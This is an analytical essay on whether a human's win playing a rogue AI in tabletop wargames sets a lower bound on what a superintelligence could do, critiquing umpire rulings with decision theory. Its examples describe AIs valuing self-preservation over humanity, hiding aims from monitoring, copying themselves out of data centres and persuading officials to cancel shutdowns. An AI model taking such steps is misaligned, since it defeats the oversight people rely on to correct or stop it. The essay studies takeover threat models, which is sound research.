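# Human play as a lower bound on superhuman AI strategy

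## What the argument says and where it comes from

A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation in which people play governments, companies or other parties to a crisis and say what they would do as it unfolds. Emergency teams use these exercises to talk through who would do what, usually with a facilitator's help, according to the EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises* entry. In some exercises about artificial intelligence, one person (the AI player) plays the AI system itself. That system may turn out to be a rogue AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and resists correction. When the AI player wins, one might conclude that a real superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could do at least as well. On this reasoning, the human result is a lower bound, meaning that the superintelligence's result could be far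 better but not worse.

In 2025 Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, played the AI in a role-playing exercise run by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI. About a dozen people took part, and other players represented the US President, his Chief of Staff and the whole field of AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and Adler's character grew more capable from round to round, including at training AI systems more powerful than itself. Adler began by rolling dice to set the AI's starting values. The organisers leave these to chance because they believe nobody yet knows how to make an AI behave as its makers want. He rolled an AI that was not evil but would choose its own preservation over the good of humanity if it had to pick one.

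He saw the problem with having a human play a superintelligence. "My plans are probably all worse than what an actual superintelligence could dream ..." he wrote. The argument starts from this admission. If a human's plans work even so, a superintelligence's better plans ought to work too.

The argument is that if a person playing the role of a rogue AI wins, a real superintelligence could win too, since it could do whatever the person did and probably more. A loss by the person does not show that a superintelligence would lose, since it might find a winning move that the person missed.

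The two halves of the argument need very different amounts of support. The first half says that if the AI player loses, a superintelligence might still win. This needs little more than the thought that a superintelligence might find a strategy the player missed. The second half says that if the AI player wins, a superintelligence could win too. This needs more support because the player won a simulation in a conference room, and the result applies to the real world only if the simulation resembles it in the respects that mattered to the win.

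The argument is also about what a superintelligence could do, not what it would do. A superintelligence might be able to take power but not want to. In Adler's game, a different dice roll would have given him an AI with the same growing powers and no conflict with humanity. Even bad values don't determine what an AI will do. In one run of the AI Futures exercise, every AI was misaligned (its aims differed from those its makers intended), yet the AIs declined to build superintelligent successors because they doubted that they could control them. One win shows, at most, that an AI can win under the conditions of that game, not that it would win reliably. Estimating the probability of takeover also requires estimates of the AI's aims and of how often the plan would work, which a single game doesn't provide.

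### How the exercise runs

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people. By its own count, the organisation had run it more than 30 times, with players including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. The game begins at the April 2027 point in *AI 2027*, the organisation's published scenario of very fast AI progress. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than humans. China has stolen the system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and is running its own copy. Research is speeding up on both sides. The organisation starts the game there because it considers this the last point in the scenario that is close to a robust prediction; after it, major governments may consider extreme moves.

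Most runs end with the development of superintelligence, but the outcomes otherwise vary considerably. In some runs, the governments let power pass to the leading company. The AI follows human intentions in some runs but not in others. Cyberattacks happen in every run, an invasion of Taiwan happens in some, and a few have escalated to a third world war. More than a dozen earlier exercises, with hundreds of people, informed the writing of *AI 2027*, so agreement between a game and that scenario doesn't independently confirm either.

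Players in these games mostly say what they do, and an umpire, also called the facilitator or game master, decides whether it works. A participant in one AI Futures exercise complained, in *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, that the format depends on how much time the game master has for quick, ad hoc calls, and wished for a simulation that could respond accurately to creative strategies. One proposal in the same discussion is to have an online crowd play the AI, because its members could work together and make the AI much smarter than any one player. Under the lower-bound argument, this would be an improvement, because a stronger human team could find wins that a lone player overlooks and so raise the lower bound. The results would still depend on the umpire's decisions.

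### Two games with opposite results

In 2026 Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, described two AI Futures exercises he had taken part in. The humans easily won one, and the AIs easily won the other.

The first game used a scenario similar to "Plan A". The American executive was far more alarmed about AI, and far more competent, than Kwa expects the real one to be, and it led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible. The pause held and the humans won. Kwa's explanation is that China has reason to accept almost any deal that guarantees it a share of the future, because if talks fail, the United States can fall back on winning the AI race and accepting some risk of takeover. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not back it because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

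In the second game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the alarmed and competent side instead. China regarded both human extinction and American dominance in AI as unacceptable, while the AI companies, Europe and the AI safety community behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality. The AI player drew the AI's goals from a range that included aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. This time there was no pause. China had less computing power and less influence abroad than the United States, and it had nothing to offer an American side that was ahead and would not compromise.

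The AI that won this second game sought power strongly but within some ethical constraints. One of its goals was to follow its developer's written specification, and the players used OpenAI's current one. The American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they looked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. During a power struggle inside one company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its users' requests. Missiles destroyed data centres during the game. Kwa also drew a lesson about AIs gaining control through persuasion early in the game, but doubted that real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones the players portrayed.

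He does not say which role he played, citing the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may report a discussion but not who took part. Readers therefore cannot tell whether "easily" is the judgment of the AI player, a beaten opponent or someone who was neither.

The first result shows something about the politics of a pause but hardly anything about how a contest with a superintelligence would go, because the humans won by pausing, which kept a superintelligence from arriving. The lower-bound argument relies on results like the second, but that result applies only under the conditions of its game, in which the AIs beat an American side that would not slow down and a Chinese side in a weak position. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, thought that China could have played more aggressively, although it had little time, with about nine months left before superintelligence.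 If the humans played below their best, the win gives a minimum for what an AI could do against opponents who were in the same position and played the same way. Bolder opponents might have held out against the same AI player.

### From the AI box to the tabletop

The reasoning is older than these exercises. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, was arguing with people who thought that a dangerous AI could be kept locked in a computer, with only a text channel to its keepers. He presents the dispute as a dialogue between two people. One is certain that no words could persuade him to let the AI out, and cannot imagine what even a superhuman mind could say to change that. The other offers to play the AI and try. Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two such games and persuaded both human gatekeepers to let him out. He announced the games that July in *AI-Box Experiments*.

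Hal Finney, a reader of the announcement, stated the first half of the argument almost immediately. Finney called the result a tribute to Yudkowsky's persuasive skills and added that a superintelligence "should be far more able to convince people", in a message that Yudkowsky (2002) quoted in his reply.

Yudkowsky's own aim at the time was narrower. People kept telling him that they could not imagine anything an AI might say to persuade them against their will, and he explained on the same mailing list that he ran the experiment to show they were wrong. A single success by a human would be enough to refute the claim that such persuasion was impossible, so he did not need to know how often a superintelligence would succeed, or against whom.

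In 2022 he used the phrase "lower-bound model" for a plan that he, a human, could describe, by which a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone if nothing in its values held it back. A superintelligence would have that plan available or would think of a better one, so the human's plan is the least that one should expect. This version involves no game, with no opponent who responds and no umpire, so its strength depends entirely on whether the imagined plan would work. Unlike the 2002 claim, which concerned what one person had done to another in conversation, this one concerns what a person can think of.

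In a tabletop exercise, as in the 2002 AI-box games, the AI player faces live opponents who want to win and may do something unexpected. This makes the exercise more demanding than writing a plan alone. As in 2022, though, much of the plan is only described, because nobody at the table breaks into a data centre or designs a new AI. The exercise is therefore less direct than the AI-box games, where the question was whether the AI player could change someone's mind and the player had to do it.

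### Who uses the argument, and for what

Adler makes the comparison in passing, while explaining what it was like to play the AI. His stated purpose is to understand the dynamics of rapid AI development well enough to steer through them. The AI Futures Project also wants the exercise to be educational. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, its team reports that people have found the game useful for building their own models of how AI will go, and hopes that an online version, perhaps with language models playing the other roles, will eventually reach millions of people. Neither Adler nor the project presents a win by the AI player as proof of anything. But the lower-bound argument is the easiest conclusion to reach for someone who has just watched a colleague playing the AI take over the world in an afternoon.

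*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* relies more heavily on the argument. It describes an exercise in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, in which its writer took part alongside well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials. The AI in the game went rogue openly, and the humans responded by unplugging servers around the world. The shutdown took months, and by the end of it a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The humans counted this as a loss, and they largely agreed that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and regain power by social engineering, by hacking or by "something we'd never even think of".

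The essay cites the game to argue that if a single escaped superintelligence could be fatal, humanity should not race ahead on the assumption that well-behaved AIs will beat the others. The game supports less than that. In play, an AI survived a slow shutdown, but its takeover was the players' forecast. The phrase about moves nobody would think of belongs to the second half of the argument, in which the superintelligence is better than any human at the table. That may well be right, but no win by an AI player supports it. The writer also grants that the humans had switched off the AIs that might have opposed the rogue one, and finds it less clear how things would go with other AIs still running.

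### Exercises in which nobody plays the AI

Many crisis exercises about AI cannot support the argument because the organisers decide the AI's moves in advance. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency at RAND, an American policy research institute. Ten to 16 participants had two hours and two turns. They played the senior officials who advise the US President on national security, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, they faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through digital systems worldwide. The AI never communicated with the participants. The paper describes no role for an AI player, and events followed a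 prepared script.

Many participants thought that an effective response to such an AI might be nearly impossible. Their reason was how far the agents had already spread, which the designers had written into the scenario. Nobody had to work out how the AI could spread that far against resistance, so this result shouldn't be grouped with the AI's win in Kwa's second game. The runs are useful for learning what officials would want to have ready: ways to trace an attack to its source, ways to shut down particular systems, and a channel to Beijing.

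RAND has continued to run games this way. Its later *Infinite Potential* synthesis on loss of control covers 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026, each using one of five set scenarios for players to respond to. On its page *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND puts its total number of simulations in the hundreds. AI companies also hold exercises, according to an Axios report cited by Tom's Hardware in October 2026 in *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. It said Anthropic, OpenAI and others were rehearsing for a rogue AI that disrupts finance, telecommunications or power. An OpenAI spokesperson described teams that "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which sounds closer to RAND's format than to the game Adler played in.

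## The argument written out as premises

Let V(player, setting) stand for the chance that a player acting as the rogue AI succeeds in a given setting, where success means taking power from humans. The player is either a human or a superintelligence, and the setting is either the game or the world. The lower-bound argument then comes down to one inequality:

V(superintelligence, world) ≥ V(human, game)

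On the right-hand side, a superintelligence replaces the human and the real world replaces the game. To separate these two changes, consider a hypothetical case in which the person playing the AI actually receives everything the game gave the AI character: the many copies running at once, the access to a company's computers, and the facts on the briefing sheet. The player still thinks with a human mind and tries the same plan on actual companies and governments. V(human, world) is the chance that the plan works.

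The inequality follows if both of these hold:

V(superintelligence, world) ≥ V(human, world)

V(human, world) ≥ V(human, game)

The upper line is the player step, because only the player changes. The lower line is the setting step, because only the setting changes.

The claim that a superintelligence is smarter than a human supports only the player step, because the setting step moves the same human from the game to the world. When Adler supposed that a superintelligence would have better plans than his, he was comparing two planners, so his remark also applies only to the player step. If the argument instead put the superintelligence in the game first and then moved it to the world, the move from game to world would still need its own support.

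Flight simulators are a parallel case. If a trainee lands safely in a simulated storm, an expert would presumably land at least as safely in the same one. But the expert's skill is not evidence of how well the simulator reproduces wind.

### Why an agent that can copy does no worse

The player step has a short proof in the simplest case, a lone decision-maker. This means an agent whose surroundings don't react to who is acting or what that agent knows.

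A plan, for this purpose, is a rule that fixes what the agent does after each thing it might observe. Suppose that every plan open to the human is also open to the superintelligence, and that a plan has the same chance of success whoever carries it out. The superintelligence can then copy the human's plan. Its best plan is the best of a collection that includes the human's, so that plan's chance of success is at least as high. Writing p(π) for the chance that plan π succeeds:

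max p(π) over the superintelligence's plans ≥ max p(π) over the human's plans

This proof does not depend on the superintelligence being smarter than the AI player. It would also hold for an agent no cleverer than the player, if that agent had the same options, information and skill. Greater intelligence is a reason to expect that the superintelligence will find better plans than the one it could have copied.

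However, the proof assumes that the agent has the information it needs to follow the human's plan. If the plan includes waiting until the security team has gone home, for example, the agent must be able to tell when they leave. Knowing exactly what the human knew is enough. A superintelligence would presumably know much more, and two classic results suggest that extra knowledge would not lead a lone decision-maker to a worse choice.

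I. J. Good, a British statistician, published one of them in 1967. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer: if a probability can be correct relative to a little evidence and another correct relative to a lot, why prefer to act on the second? Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's answer step by step. An agent must choose among several acts without knowing which of several hypotheses is true. It can choose at once, or it can first make an observation that costs nothing. Let P(Hᵢ) be the agent's probability for hypothesis i, P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) the probability of observing result k if that hypothesis is true, and uᵢⱼ the value to the agent of act j under that hypothesis. Define

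f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

Here f(j, k) is what act j contributes to the agent's expected value through the cases in which it observes result k. An agent that chooses without looking must pick one act for all results, so its expected value is maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result, so its expected value is Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). The sum of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums, so looking first is at least as good. If a successful takeover attempt has value 1 and a failed one has value 0, the expected value is the chance of success.

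For example, suppose an AI wants to copy itself out through one of two data centres, and its opponents are watching one of them. It thinks there is a 60% chance that they are watching the northern centre and a 40% chance that they are watching the southern one. It gets out 90% of the time through the unwatched centre and 10% of the time through the watched one. If it has to choose immediately, it should go south, which gives it a 58% chance of getting out. If it can first read a staff rota that correctly shows which centre is watched 80% of the time, it can avoid that centre and raise its chance to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. If the rota were right only 55% of the time, the AI should go south whatever the rota showed, and its chance would stay at 58%.

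Before Good, Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the argument in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published related arguments in 1931. As Torsell reconstructs it, Hosiasson's paper contains two arguments with different assumptions. In the first, the probabilities that guide a bettor match the real frequencies of events, and the better-informed bettor actually gains at least as much. The second drops this assumption, and the bettor can then count only on a higher *expected* gain, calculated from the bettor's own probabilities.

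V is supposed to be a real chance of success, so the lower-bound argument needs something like Hosiasson's stronger assumption. Suppose the opponents plant a false rota that is right only half the time, but the AI believes it is 80% reliable. The AI then expects to succeed 74% of the time but actually succeeds 50% of the time, which is worse than if it had never looked at the rota. A superintelligence might well be hard to fool in this way, but that is a claim about its judgment that doesn't follow from Good's theorem.

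The other result doesn't depend on the agent's probabilities. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, compared sources of information, which he called experiments. An experiment gives a probability for each possible observation in each possible state of the world. Together with a rule for acting on what one observes, it produces a list of expected losses, one for each state. One experiment is more informative than another if, whatever actions are available, every list that an agent can attain with the other is also attainable with it. Blackwell showed that this amounts to saying that, for any list attainable with the less informative experiment, the more informative one allows a list with no greater loss in any state. As *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* explains, an agent that minimises its expected loss therefore does at least as well with the more informative experiment, whatever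 probabilities it starts from.

This applies the copying argument to information. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes the test as whether one can generate the poorer signal from the richer one by adding randomness. An AI that sees for certain which data centre its opponents are watching could imitate the 80% rota by replacing what it sees with a wrong answer one time in five, at random. It would then have the same 74% chance as an AI with the rota. It has no reason to do this, since acting on what it sees gives 90%, but because it could, its best result can't be lower than 74%. In 1951 Blackwell proved that a source that passes this test is always the more informative one, but he proved the converse only for problems with two possible states. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof that the two ways of comparing experiments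 are equivalent, and extended it to experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

Knowing more in general is not enough to meet Blackwell's condition. An AI might know far more chemistry, law and computer science than any person and still lack the one fact the AI player's plan depended on, such as which official was open to a bribe. That AI can't reproduce the player's information by blurring its own, so the proof doesn't guarantee that it will do as well as the player.

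In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms identifies some assumptions that Good's proof leaves unstated. One is that gathering information doesn't change the situation or remove an option. His example is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment, and lights it to make sure it works. An AI that probes a company's network to find out how well defended it is may make the same mistake if the probe sets off an alarm. The agent must also be certain that it will revise its beliefs properly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who learns correctly from the evidence and then picks the worst option available. Nobody expects a superintelligence to do that, but the example shows that an agent can have a good plan available and not choose it.

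Good's theorem also depends on which theory of rational choice one adopts. It holds in Leonard Savage's standard theory, where the agent judges each act by what it would bring about. Skyrms shows that it fails in evidential decision theory, where the agent judges each act by how good a sign it would be. In his example, a good predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take a second box of $1,000 as well. She offers a free look inside the closed box, and her predictions are just as reliable for people who get this offer. An evidential agent declines because it foresees that after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, which would be a sign that the closed box was empty. The copying proof still holds, because the better plan is still available, but an evidential agent may decline the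 information that would lead it to that plan.

### The five premises

To get from these proofs to a claim about a real AI, the argument needs five premises.

The options premise is that every move the AI player made would be open to the real AI. If the player hired a hundred people through shell companies, the real AI would need a way to pay them. The knowledge premise is that the real AI would know, or could find out, everything the AI player relied on. The player step needs both premises, because without them the real AI could not copy the AI player's plan. It also needs the competence premise, that the real AI would be at least as good as the AI player at everything the plan requires. The proof assumed that a plan has the same chance of success whoever carries it out, and the competence premise justifies assuming that the real AI's chance is no lower. This premise also has to cover the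 kind of judgment that the false rota tested.

The claim that the AI is smarter supports these three premises to different degrees. It directly supports the competence premise, at least for tasks that require thought. It supports the knowledge premise to the extent that the AI can work out or look up what it doesn't know. It gives much less support to the options premise, because intelligence alone doesn't give an AI an internet connection, although it might help the AI persuade someone to provide one.

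The adjudication premise, which supports the setting step, is that moves that succeeded in the game would succeed about as often in the real world. Intelligence is irrelevant to this premise, which concerns how accurately the umpire judges a human's moves.

The response premise is that people would react to the real AI as the other players reacted to the person playing the AI. Both steps need it. The setting step replaces players who gave up an afternoon with officials who have real careers, and the player step has them face an AI instead of a person. The proof for a lone decision-maker doesn't cover other people's reactions. When other people react, an advantage can even do harm. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, recalls the classical observation that extra information can lower a player's payoff in equilibrium, though he rejects the comparison of two different games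 on which it rests.

The conclusion follows from the five premises, at least approximately. The human's plan would work about as well in the world as in the game, and the superintelligence could copy it, so the superintelligence's chance of success would be at least about as high. This lower bound is somewhat vague because the adjudication premise includes the phrase "about as often".

The conclusion could still be true if a premise failed. For example, a superintelligence without the player's bank account might have another plan that needs no money. But the human's win would then no longer support the conclusion, and anyone arguing for it would have to say what the other plan is or why one should exist. An umpire can also err in the other direction, by ruling that moves fail when they would really have succeeded. The human would then do better in the world than in the game, so the setting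 step would still hold.

### A plan with four steps

Suppose the AI player's plan has four steps, all of which have to work. The AI must copy itself out of its developer's data centre, rent computers under false names, make enough money to keep them running, and talk a minister out of ordering a shutdown. The umpire gives each step a 0.9 chance of success, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, and rolls dice. The whole plan then has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 chance of success, or about 0.66.

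Suppose the umpire was right about three of the steps and badly wrong about the data centre. The developer limits how much data can leave the building, so the real chance of getting out is 0.2. The limit is in the hardware, so cleverness doesn't raise that chance. The superintelligence is far better than the human at everything else and never fails the other three steps.

| | Copy itself out | Rent computers | Make money | Persuade the minister | Whole plan |
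|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, game | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Human, world | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Superintelligence, world | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

The player step holds here, since the superintelligence's chance in the world is 0.20 and the human's would be 0.15. The setting step fails, and so does the lower-bound claim, because the superintelligence does much worse in the world than the human did in the game. Moving the plan into the world divides its chance of success by 4.5. Replacing the human with a perfect performer on the other three steps multiplies it by only about 1.4, because the human was already good at them and no chance can exceed 1. The better the umpire makes the human look on those steps, the less a superintelligence can make up for an error elsewhere.

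Several small errors can produce the same failure. Suppose the umpire was slightly generous throughout, and each step really has a 0.8 chance of success. The human would then succeed 41% of the time in the world. A superintelligence that made two of the four steps certain would succeed 64% of the time, still just short of the human's 66% in the game. Small errors like these are probably harder to notice than a single large one, since no individual ruling looks unreasonable.

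One reply is that a superintelligence would see that the data centre was the weak point and look for a way around it. It might find one, but the human's plan would then no longer set the minimum.

### Possible once and likely

Even V(human, game) is harder to learn than it looks. In the four-step example the umpire stated the chances, but in most exercises people see only whether the AI player won. A win shows that the chance of winning was above zero, but not that it was high.

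One win establishes little about a player's win rate, as the one-sided 95% lower limit shows. This limit is the win rate below which a result as good as the one observed would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. After one win in one game, the limit is just 5%, since a player with a 5% win rate has a 5% chance of winning a single game. Three wins in three games raise it to about 37%, because 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. A player would need 29 wins in a row to raise it above 90%. After one win and one loss, the limit is about 2.5%.

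These figures apply only to games like the one people played, with the same scenario, an equally strict umpire, and players of similar skill on both sides. They also hold only if somebody counts every game. If people mostly write up the exercises in which the AI wins, a string of published wins is much weaker evidence of how often it wins. Pooling the AI Futures Project's runs would therefore make little sense, since the AI faced different opponents even in the two that Kwa described.

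For some purposes, it is enough to show that an outcome is possible, as it was for Yudkowsky in 2002. Inferring from the game that an outcome is possible in the world requires weaker premises, because each move only has to be capable of succeeding there, however rarely. In the four-step example, a superintelligence could take over by following the human's plan, with a one-in-five chance of success. That chance would be alarming if it were real, but it is less than a third of the chance implied by the game, and a government deciding how much to spend on data-centre security would want to know which figure to believe.

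Repeated attempts can also make an unlikely success likely. If an AI could try a plan with a 20% chance five times, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once, about the same as the human's chance in the game. The attempts probably wouldn't be independent, since a failed attempt to leave a data centre would tend to alert the people guarding it. Whether later attempts improved the AI's chances would depend on how much the guards learned from the failure and how quickly they acted on it.

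## Abilities granted by the umpire rather than shown by the player

An AI player in a tabletop exercise makes two kinds of moves. A performed move is a feat the player carries out during the game. If the AI player talks the person playing the President out of a shutdown, the player has actually changed someone's mind. An announced move is a feat the player only declares, and the umpire decides whether it succeeds. If the AI player declares that the AI breaks into a company's servers and copies itself abroad, the umpire agrees or rolls dice, and if the move succeeds, everyone carries on as though it had happened.

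"If a human can do it, a superintelligence can" applies directly only to moves the player actually performs. When a player announces a hack and the umpire rules it successful, the player has shown that a human can think of hacking the company at that point in the game, but not that a human can carry out the hack. A superintelligence could presumably think of it too, but whether it would work depends on the company's defences, which the game represents only through the umpire's opinion of them. For these moves, the lower-bound argument depends heavily on the adjudication premise, that moves which succeed in the game would succeed about as often in the world.

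Many moves are partly performed and partly announced. An AI player who conceals the AI's aims from the other players for three rounds has really deceived them, but the player can only announce that those aims are hidden from a company's monitoring software. Bribing an official is partly performed if another participant plays the official and has to accept, although the money is imaginary. Even the AI-box games, which consist almost entirely of talk, let the AI player dictate the results of simulated tests. Readers of an account of an AI player's win can check who made each step of the plan succeed.

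### How an assumption comes back as a result

An umpire needs a reason to let an announced move succeed. When the scenario makes the AI superintelligent, the reason is often that a superintelligence could surely do it. That assumption keeps the game moving and may be true, but the AI's win is then not evidence of what a superintelligence could do, because the umpire assumed the ability that made the win possible.

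Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the problem exact. Let W be the hypothesis that a superintelligence could break into a certain well-defended data centre, and suppose the umpire rules that the break-in succeeds. Then

odds of W after the ruling = odds of W before the ruling × P(ruling | W) / P(ruling | not W)

Here P(ruling | W) is the probability that the umpire would allow the break-in if W is true, and P(ruling | not W) is the probability that the umpire would allow it if W is false. An umpire who allows it because the scenario makes the AI superintelligent would allow it whether or not W is true. Both probabilities are therefore 1, so the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change.

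An umpire who knows a lot about data-centre security provides better evidence. Suppose this umpire allows 80% of the break-ins that would work in the world and 40% of those that would not. The fraction is then 2, and a reader who gave W a probability of 50% should raise it to about 67%. This is real evidence, but it consists of the expert's opinion, which the reader could have got by asking, without a game. It also doesn't accumulate as experimental results do, because an expert who allows the same break-in in ten games is repeating the same opinion.

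A game in which players announce moves rather than carry them out can still support a conditional conclusion. Suppose the umpire grants an AI's break-in, and the players representing the company and the government then spend two rounds blaming China. Their confusion is real, so it is some evidence that if an AI could break in, people like them would be slow to find out who did it. Whether an AI could break in requires separate evidence.

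### The verdict in Washington

This problem is unusually clear in the Washington exercise, in which the humans unplugged servers around the world and still considered themselves the losers. David Krueger, an AI researcher, describes the exercise in his newsletter, The Real AI, but does not say how the group decided that a copy of the AI had escaped, or that it could stay hidden on a few computers during a worldwide search. The AI's return to power was only a forecast the participants made after the game.

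So the AI's superhuman ability was assumed twice, once to explain how it survived and once to explain why survival counted as winning. People who thought a hunted AI on a handful of machines was nearly harmless would have scored the same final position as a human victory. They might have asked whether a few computers could run such a system at a useful speed, or how it would pay for more without attracting attention. Krueger has argued in an online comment that people cannot stop a rogue AI that is already loose from taking over unless they track down or contain all the copies. Someone who holds that view could have predicted the result without hearing any of the AI's plan.

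The forecast is some evidence, since people with experience of AI and government made it together. But the human players' choices are better evidence, because the players actually decided, under some pressure, to unplug everything.

### What limits a player's announcements

How much an AI player can announce depends on the rules, and some games have hardly any. The Endgame, designed by D. Scott Phoenix, put about 40 players into roles such as OpenAI, the US government, investors and the public, with three people playing "The AI". A game designer who attended a preview in Berkeley found that it did not model resources. The OpenAI team could release a new model, or the Chinese team could launch a cyberattack, just by declaring it. Only the players' imagination, their characters' motives and the game master's discretion limited what a team could do in a turn. Phoenix designed it this way because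 he needed a game that people could learn very quickly.

The players at the preview were also unsure whether "The AI" was a superintelligence acting for itself or a group of criminals misusing powerful models. An umpire can hardly judge whether a move is within an actor's abilities without knowing what the actor is.

The game designer proposed a successor in which teams would have to spend five resources: fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. That would help, since an AI player who wanted a thousand robots would first have to get a factory. But he also wanted the AI team to gain abilities in tiers until, near the top, it became "virtually unstoppable" unless the whole world dropped everything to fight it, because he thought an even contest would be a poor analogue for reality. He may be right, but a late AI win in that game would result from the tiers, so it would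 not be evidence for the assumption behind them.

Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, shows how far added rules can reduce this dependence on the umpire. Its early versions had no fixed rules for resolving actions, and Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) reported in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* that outcomes depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", or picture of how the world works. The designers then added a tree of technologies that players must develop in order, a limit of two policy actions per team per turn, and running totals of each team's budget and military, cyber and diplomatic power.

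*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews what the three main facilitators of Intelligence Rising learned from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. The game still needed "significant on-the-spot judgement from the facilitator". Facilitators differed somewhat in how they resolved the nationalisation of a company and how they decided whether an advanced AI system turned out to be safe. No team plays the AI, so the game's results don't bear directly on the lower-bound argument, but the safety ruling can determine whether the game contains a rogue AI at all. After years of refinement, that ruling still depended partly on who ran the session.

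Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The facilitators had helped design the game, and they say they pushed its stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks. They also compared notes regularly, so their impressions were not independent, and they had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Because the question here depends on the facilitators' rulings, 43 games run by three people in regular contact should count as closer to three independent opinions than to 43, and perhaps closer to one.

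### Millennium Challenge 2002

Military planners have argued about announced moves for much longer, and with far more money at stake. Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million exercise that combined live troops with computer-simulated forces, was meant to test a new way of fighting that relied on speed and superior information. The U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* states that more than 13,500 personnel took part from 25 locations and describes the exercise as the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing force, Red, against the American force, Blue, in a fictional Gulf crisis set in 2007.

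Van Riper concluded that Blue intended to attack no matter what he did, so he struck first, in a coordinated attack on the ships in the Gulf by surface forces, aircraft and missiles. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) gives his own account. The Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

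How many ships the attack sank depended on who judged the hits. A retired Navy officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare reviewed the simulated hits and judged that the losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The group controlling the exercise ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper called the group's figure "re-engineered" and wrote that it was based on the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue the exercise.

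Critics have also argued that the strike could not have happened in a real sea. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), an essay on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, collects their claims. According to one account, attributed to generals who were involved, the staff had switched off the simulation of the ships' defences because it kept shooting at airliners. According to the same account, the computer moved the ships to match the positions of real vessels, which were exercising in a small area much closer to shore than a fleet would go in wartime. Stuart Slade, a naval analyst, claimed that Red's forces appeared from nowhere and that its small boats would probably have sunk under the weight of their missiles. Another story is that Red's motorcycle couriers delivered messages at the speed of radio.

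The essay could not establish which version is true. It notes that the 752-page official report does not attribute the fleet's loss to the simulation faults. These are therefore allegations, some of them quite plausible.

Van Riper answered several of these objections in advance, in a report he wrote within weeks of the strike. Red had to provide detailed evidence for every capability it asked for, and he thought the standard for acceptance was high. He acknowledged that a fault in the linked simulations left Blue's missiles unable to shoot down missiles fired from aircraft. When the Navy officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile, his count of lost ships fell by one, the cruiser *Antietam*. That correction would be too small if the defences were off against every kind of missile, as the generals' account suggests. Van Riper also wrote that Red's small boats had minimal effects,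 so the strike did not depend on them even if Slade is right about their weight, though popular retellings tend to give them the main role.

According to his report, the control group had brought Blue's ships into the Gulf before play began and had forbidden Red to lay mines or attack them on the way. Van Riper considered this a handicap to Red because it ruled out much of his plan for keeping Blue at a distance. A critic could equally say that it helped Red by putting the targets within reach.

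Van Riper's couriers are the closest parallel to an AI player's announcements. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) points out that the Taliban used couriers once they realised that their radios were insecure. Couriers can deliver orders in advance for a planned attack, but a force that depends on them reacts slowly. Van Riper used them for the most sensitive messages, kept other channels for urgent ones, and relied on commanders who knew his intentions well enough to act without instructions. If the umpires did let the couriers travel at radio speed, they turned a feasible move into an impossible one, even though no one had announced anything strange. An umpire in an AI exercise can easily do the same. For example, an AI could certainly rent computers, but the umpire decides whether it rents ten or ten thousand before the next turn.

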